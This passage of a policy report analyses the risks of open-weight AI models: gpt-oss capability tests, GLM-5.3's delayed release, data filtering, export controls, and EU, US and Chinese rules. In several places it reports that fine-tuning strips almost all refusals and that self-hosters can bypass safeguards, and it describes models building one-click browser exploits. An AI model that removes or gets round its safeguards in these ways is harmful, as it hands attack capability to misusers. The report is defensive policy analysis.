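| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Clearly better than all three | Worse |
| Four tests by the non-profit SecureBio, on average | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek-R1-0528 with web access | Similar |

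Fine-tuning made little difference on cybersecurity tests. Any improvement on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. None of the models completed an attack on a simulated network without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching public code for flaws might accept that many attempts, but making them on a live system would risk detection. The model failed mostly because it planned poorly and used tools clumsily, and more training on security puzzles did not fix this.

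OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier.

The cyber evidence supports that decision well, because the model was weak even after training with OpenAI's own methods. The biology evidence is less decisive. The fine-tuned model was most clearly ahead of competing open-weight models on the unpublished protocols, which experts had written from their own laboratory work. No developer could have trained on those questions in advance, so this result deserves more weight than those from public tests. The unmodified gpt-oss was also clearly ahead on these questions.

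Part of that advantage may come from the set-up, because Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival models or give them the same tools. The comparison therefore understates what an attacker could already do with the rival models, which makes the finding of a small marginal risk more convincing. But Wallace and colleagues used limited training data and simple tools, so a skilled attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did. OpenAI was also judging its own product, although it took outside advice and SecureBio helped run some of the tests.

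A result like this soon goes out of date. The month before, OpenAI had already treated a closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High capability in biology. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models could reach that level if progress continues, and they warn that a series of releases could reach it in small steps.

### Delay and staged access

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for about two weeks. It said the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it needed time to test and strengthen its controls, Axios reported. Selected security partners got access first. An expert quoted by Baptista and Chen said that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. The weights came out on 25 August, three days ahead of schedule, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*, or on 28 August, according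 to KIberblick.

Z.ai added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. It also planned to reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. Only the trained refusals come with the weights. The company acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model after release.

The delay therefore helped mainly by giving defenders time. Z.ai said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, in software that included the Linux kernel. It offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. But the two-week delay was short compared with the four to seven months by which open-weight models trailed closed ones in cybersecurity, and a repair protects people only after they install it. A developer that wants a delay to matter should wait to release the model until the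 most important repairs have reached users.

The marginal-risk argument would not have justified this release, because GLM-5.3 is far better than Kimi K3 at developing attacks, according to Z.ai's own figures. Z.ai instead argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have tools as good as those Anthropic gives to selected organisations. Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with such skills would make cyber threats grow faster. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the alarm may be exaggerated, citing the British and American test of Kimi K3. But GLM-5.3 scores 22 points higher than Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, so that test is weak evidence about GLM-5.3.

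A developer can learn more from a longer staged release, but others may rebuild the model in the meantime, as happened with GPT-2. Kapoor and colleagues point out that hosting companies know which models their customers run, so a developer could also arrange some monitoring with them. This would cover many users of a model as large as GLM-5.3, but not an attacker with the hardware to run it.

### Filtering the training data

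A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. OpenAI filtered hazardous material, especially about biology, from the text used to train gpt-oss, and cut several biology datasets by about half. To see whether these cuts worked, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without them. After they removed both models' refusals, the two did about equally well on biology.

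The cut therefore brought no obvious gain in safety. Wallace and colleagues found this potentially encouraging, because attackers may not gain much by training the model on more biology, though they did not test that directly. Stricter filtering might work better, since OpenAI reduced those datasets instead of removing them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025), which Wallace and colleagues cite, claims that filtering can build tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models.

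Filtering is less promising for cyber ability, which develops from ordinary programming skill. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all its gains came from later training, and filtering the base model's training text would not have prevented them. Z.ai says the model's cyber ability developed faster than expected, but Axios reports that the company deliberately let the model practise finding flaws. A developer worried about this ability can leave out such practice, though general programming training may still improve the model's cyber skills.

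### Safeguards that resist later changes

OpenAI's test of gpt-oss confirmed that further training can remove almost all of a model's refusals. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes a similar test that Anthropic ran on GLM-5.3 after its release. Anthropic's researchers weakened the model's refusals, and it could still do most of its normal work. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, but its result agrees with what OpenAI found in its own model.

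CAISI found GLM-5.2 potentially harder to jailbreak with clever wording than other Chinese open-weight models, but noted that people who run a model themselves can bypass its safeguards even if it resists jailbreaks well. Researchers are working on training methods that would make a model hard to fine-tune for harmful tasks. Wallace and colleagues list these among the approaches developers will probably need for future releases, but did not rely on them for gpt-oss.

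AISI concludes that no current approach guarantees safety, but that combining several could meaningfully reduce the risk. Until stronger methods have survived determined attempts to break them, a developer should decide whether to release a model based on what it can do with its refusals removed.

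## Using the lag in public policy

Closed models usually gain a dangerous ability before open-weight ones do, so governments get some warning before anyone can download a model that has it. For cyber skills, this warning lasted about four to seven months in 2026. Defenders can find and fix many software flaws in that time, but the fixes may reach users too late. At the start of December 2026, developers in the European Union, the United States and China could still publish weights, though the EU had placed extra duties on developers of the largest models and China had proposed export licences for its strongest models.

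### The case for preparation

Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* calls the lag an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can strengthen their defences. AISI's preparation time is the same idea applied to cybersecurity. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation more generally, as reducing the harm expected from a capability that has spread to a given extent. The paper recommends adaptation because controlling who has advanced models gets harder as more developers build them, and because such controls also block useful applications.

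Toner notes that the best model costs more to train each year, while the cost of matching any particular model falls. A rule about the frontier therefore has to cover only the few companies with enormous computing clusters, but a rule about a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, has to cover more people every year. Toner compares the second case to a world in which nuclear weapons needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch everyone who owned a large plot of land.

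She concludes that trying to indefinitely prevent dangerous models from spreading would be invasive and would fail, but she supports short delays that give defenders more time. Her argument concerns people who misuse AI, and she is much less confident that adaptation would protect against AI systems that escape human control.

The argument for preparation has three premises:

1. Somebody notices the capability when closed models reach it.
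2. Defenders get access to those models at that point.
3. Defenders finish their work before an equally capable open-weight model arrives.

For software flaws, simple arithmetic shows whether the time is long enough:

time to spare = lag − (time to notice + time to get access + time to repair + time to deliver the repair)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the lag is 180 days. Testers take 30 days to recognise a new ability, the developer takes another 30 to give defenders access, and the defenders need 90 to repair the most serious flaws. If the updates then take 60 days to reach most users, the total is 210 days, and attackers have the open-weight model a month before those users are protected. In this example, halving the time updates take to reach users would help as much as adding a month to the lag.

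### Noticing the danger and getting access

Testers noticed the cyber advance of April 2026 quickly. AISI recorded some of the largest jumps since it began testing in 2023, and international warnings followed. But AISI could measure these jumps only because Anthropic and OpenAI let outsiders test their models. A company that keeps a model to itself may have a new ability for months before anyone else learns of it.

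Defenders can also start preparing before any model has the ability, if someone forecasts it. Toner thought preparation time had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens, because developers' own tests suggested that such models were close. Better forecasts would give defenders more time without delaying any release. However, Toner also warned that a new technique could suddenly make already downloaded models much better at hacking, giving defenders no warning.

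Organisations do not have equal access to new models and repairs. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. Saini's *AI Openness* describes a similar pattern among companies that sell protection against flaws found by AI. They collect the flaws in a private clearing house, develop repairs in secret, and deliver them to paying subscribers or vetted members before telling the public. Chainguard launched one such service, Athena, in June 2026, with members including the bank BNY and the network company Cisco. The companies justify the secrecy by pointing out that attackers can turn a published repair into a working attack within hours. But a small hospital outside these schemes has less time to prepare than a large bank inside them, even though the lag is the same for both.

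### Getting repairs to users

According to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, after gaining early access to Mythos Preview. That was about as many as it had fixed in the previous 14 months combined. The count does not show how many of the bugs an attacker could have exploited, but it is good evidence that defenders can repair software much faster with a frontier model.

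In the $1,000 attacks on Firefox that Epoch AI reported in October, GLM-5.3 worked from public fixes that Mozilla had not yet shipped. It produced "one-click" exploits, which need only one click from the victim.

Preparation is complete only once users have the repaired software, because until then the published fix can help an attacker find the flaw. An open-weight model that is too weak to discover a flaw may still be able to exploit one that a fix reveals. For such flaws, defenders have less time than open models' lag in finding new flaws would suggest.

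Epoch AI's result covers one open-weight model and one program, Firefox, so it cannot show how often attackers would succeed elsewhere. But Firefox is a fairly easy case for defenders because it can update itself. Hospital equipment and factory controls often need a technician to install updates, so their owners probably need more time than the lag gives them.

### What each policy assumes about the lag

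| Policy | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Monitoring | Closed models give early warning of what open-weight ones will soon do |
| Hardening defences | The lag is at least as long as the work takes |
| Rules on closed models | The rule can do some good before people can download an equal model |
| Limits on open release | The rule covers the developers who would otherwise publish |
| Export controls | Developers with less compute take noticeably longer to catch up |

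Monitoring is the cheapest of these policies and restricts nobody. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, recommended it in a July 2024 report on open weights. NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds for particular risks, and act if warranted.

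AISI and CAISI have since done much of this work, and defenders can use their measurements of the cyber lag to estimate how long they have to prepare. But monitoring does not prevent harm by itself, and a government that discovers a dangerous ability after publication cannot recall the weights. Testing a model before publication avoids this problem but depends on the developer's cooperation. A government also needs to decide beforehand how it will respond if a test finds a dangerous ability, because the time between the test and publication may be too short to design a policy.

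Hardening defences depends least on measuring the lag correctly. For cybersecurity, Toner suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building frontier models into security software, and planning for recovery from a large attack. For biology, she suggests measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing broadly effective vaccines and antiviral drugs, and stockpiling protective equipment. She offers these as illustrations because she is not an expert in either field. Many of these measures would be useful even if the lag were zero, since they also protect against human attackers and natural epidemics.

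The main objections are that firms may not pay for protection that mostly benefits others, and that a vaccine programme takes far longer than six months. The Firefox finding also gives open-source developers a difficult choice. They can publish a repair at once so that volunteers can check it, or keep it secret until the update is ready so that attackers have less time to exploit the flaw.

### Rules on closed models

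A government can restrict a closed model quickly because one company controls access to it. The US Commerce Department did so on 12 June 2026, when it told Anthropic that exporting Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States, required a licence. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all its customers (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

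Such a rule can keep a dangerous ability from attackers while defenders prepare, but only until people can download an equally capable model. That can happen very soon for general ability; Kimi K3 passed Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's combined score within two and a half months. The rule would have been useful for longer against cyberattack development, because GLM-5.3 still scored far below Fable 5 on ExploitBench that August. A regulator therefore needs to know the lag for the specific ability it is worried about.

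A restriction like this order can also reduce the time defenders have to prepare. Companies that used the two models for defence lost access along with everyone else, while open developers could keep working. A licence that exempted vetted defenders would preserve their access, but officials would then have to decide who counts as a defender.

The lag strengthens the case for testing closed models before release. New abilities have usually appeared in closed models first, so testing them also gives a government early warning of what future open-weight models may be able to do, even if it has no power over the developers of those models.

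### Limits on open release

The best argument for limiting open releases is that nobody can reverse them. A government could ban the release of models above a certain level of ability, require testing before release, or impose a delay. Toner considers the existing delay between private frontier models and equally good open ones valuable, and would support targeted efforts to extend it.

Weights cross borders easily, which makes it hard for any one country to restrict them. Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models, so a US ban on releases by American developers would leave the lag almost unchanged. A US ban on using Chinese models would stop law-abiding companies but not criminals, who could still download them from elsewhere. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that even nuclear nonproliferation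 has needed decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Nonproliferation could be enforced because the weapons need enriched uranium, a physical material that governments can control.

Limits on open release have drawbacks even if they work. AISI says that some safety research requires the weights, including part of its own work on how models operate internally. Without open releases, researchers would need permission from the companies whose products they examine. Limits would also concentrate power, because during the lag a few companies and the customers they approve have abilities that nobody else has. A longer lag gives defenders more time, but it also prolongs that advantage.

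AI companies' positions on regulating open-weight models are not good evidence about the size of the risk, because the companies have commercial interests in the outcome. In July 2026 OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter against regulating these models. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* notes that most of the large companies behind the letter have business interests in open models. It also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models, whose low prices threaten both companies.

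### Export controls on chips

Export controls are meant to lengthen the lag by making it harder for other countries to train competing models. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China for this and other reasons. Toner considers chip controls useless against someone with eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting how many developers can build the largest clusters. The controls can therefore delay an open-weight model's release but not prevent people from running the model once it is public.

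The controls may add only a modest delay. By the catch-up formula, even doubling the leader's compute advantage would add less than two months to a six-month lag. The controls are also difficult to enforce. In July a White House official, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot, one of the companies they were meant to slow, of illegally acquiring Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips.

Controls on model weights protect closed models from transfer or theft. A US rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, but it did not cover published weights. The Trump administration withdrew it that May. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models if they apply at the right points, since developers have no control over the weights after publication.

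### The EU's compute threshold

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates open models more lightly unless they are among the most powerful. A developer of a general-purpose model normally has to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. The Act waives this requirement if the developer releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its weights, its architecture and information on its use. The developer must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

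The waiver does not apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer of a model in this group must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A developer may argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. The Commission can also add a model that falls below this threshold to the group because of its capabilities or reach.

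Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took 4.9 × 10^24. Both are below the threshold, so the presumption does not apply to them. The original GPT-4 is above it, though it is a much weaker model than Kimi K2.5. Some open-weight models, such as Llama 3.1 405B, are also above it. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) puts the largest Chinese training runs at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is also above the threshold.

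A compute threshold is practical because developers know roughly where a model will fall before they train it. But as training a capable model takes less compute, a fixed threshold misses a growing number of them. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, an ability that first took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, would take less than 10^25 after about a year. Estimates of that rate vary widely, but under any of the usual estimates, the threshold works better for finding the first model with a new ability than for covering the open-weight models that match it later.

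The Commission can fill this gap by designating individual models. It would have to designate an open-weight model before the weights are published, because reducing risk and tracking incidents are much harder once other people have copies.

### Federal and state policy in the United States

No federal rule prevents a US developer from publishing a model's weights. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary programme in which companies submit advanced models for government review. On 4 August, White House officials told companies that the programme would not cover open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) reports that the exclusion applied "at least for now".

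National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI, and that formal regulation would strangle innovation and quickly become obsolete. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants mandatory government reviews of powerful models, both open and closed. Amodei has the better argument about risk, since a failed test is most useful when the developer can still decide not to publish the model. But a US requirement would be hard to enforce on a developer in China.

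Much of the later debate concerns dependence on Chinese models. In September a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones advanced in Congress, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the government to make safer American open-weight models a national priority. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a legal safe harbour for open weights, which would protect those who meet its conditions from liability.

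In November, two Republican-led House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese models, which Uren (2026) summarises in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*. According to the report, 60% of American token requests through the service OpenRouter in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token. The committees recommended building up domestic open-weight models, along with chip controls and action against distillation. Uren found their account of the specific security risks vague.

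The administration was also considering requiring companies to disclose their use of Chinese models, according to Reuters' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Officials had not yet restricted the models or punished their developers. A disclosure rule might change which models companies choose, but it would not affect the lag or stop an attacker.

Policy may change in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports support in both parties for tighter chip controls in the annual defence bill, and suggests that the states may act faster than Congress. California already requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Its law applies to both open and closed models and does not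 forbid their release. ChinaTalk found no released Chinese model above that threshold as of 20 October, so the law did not cover the leading open-weight models.

### China's proposed export licences

China's leader, Xi Jinping, endorsed open-source AI in a speech in July 2026. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi also called for AI to remain secure and controllable, and that the government had not decided how to balance the two aims.

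The clearest sign of its thinking came on 16 October. China's Ministry of Commerce, in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of export controls, together with 17 from other fields. The draft would require licences to export the core technology of large models, including their weights, if a model meets any of three tests:

- Its training took at least 10^26 FLOP.
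- It has at least two trillion weights.
- It ranks among the top ten in the world on measures such as performance, use or training efficiency.

ChinaTalk counts only four Chinese models with more than two trillion weights since mid-2024, including Kimi K3. A company could stay below that limit by designing a smaller model, but the ranking test is broad enough to cover many other models.

The draft is more favourable to open release than these tests suggest. It excludes technology already public, so it would not affect weights that people can download today. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026) reports the ministry's explanation that companies releasing AI technology as open source would get automatic licences, in most cases as soon as they applied. Foreign customers could also keep using Chinese models through an API without a licence. However, the draft would ban exports of technology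 for generating malicious code and require licences for AI tools that help find software flaws.

The proposal was still a draft on 17 November, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). But since 16 October, companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies in advance. This requirement has not stopped open releases. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), a social media account affiliated with state television said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad.

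Some developers have already become more cautious. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber skills of new models before release, and that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model. The cuts could lengthen the lag in cyber skills without affecting the general lag. Alibaba's decision is weaker evidence of the government's influence, because the company had often kept its best models closed before the export ban was proposed.

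If the licences remain automatic, the rules should have little effect on the general lag. They might shorten it for a time, because companies have a reason to publish large models before the rules take effect. But a licensing system would let the government refuse or delay particular releases. Since Chinese companies publish most of the leading open-weight models, such refusals could lengthen the lag more than any US limit on American developers.
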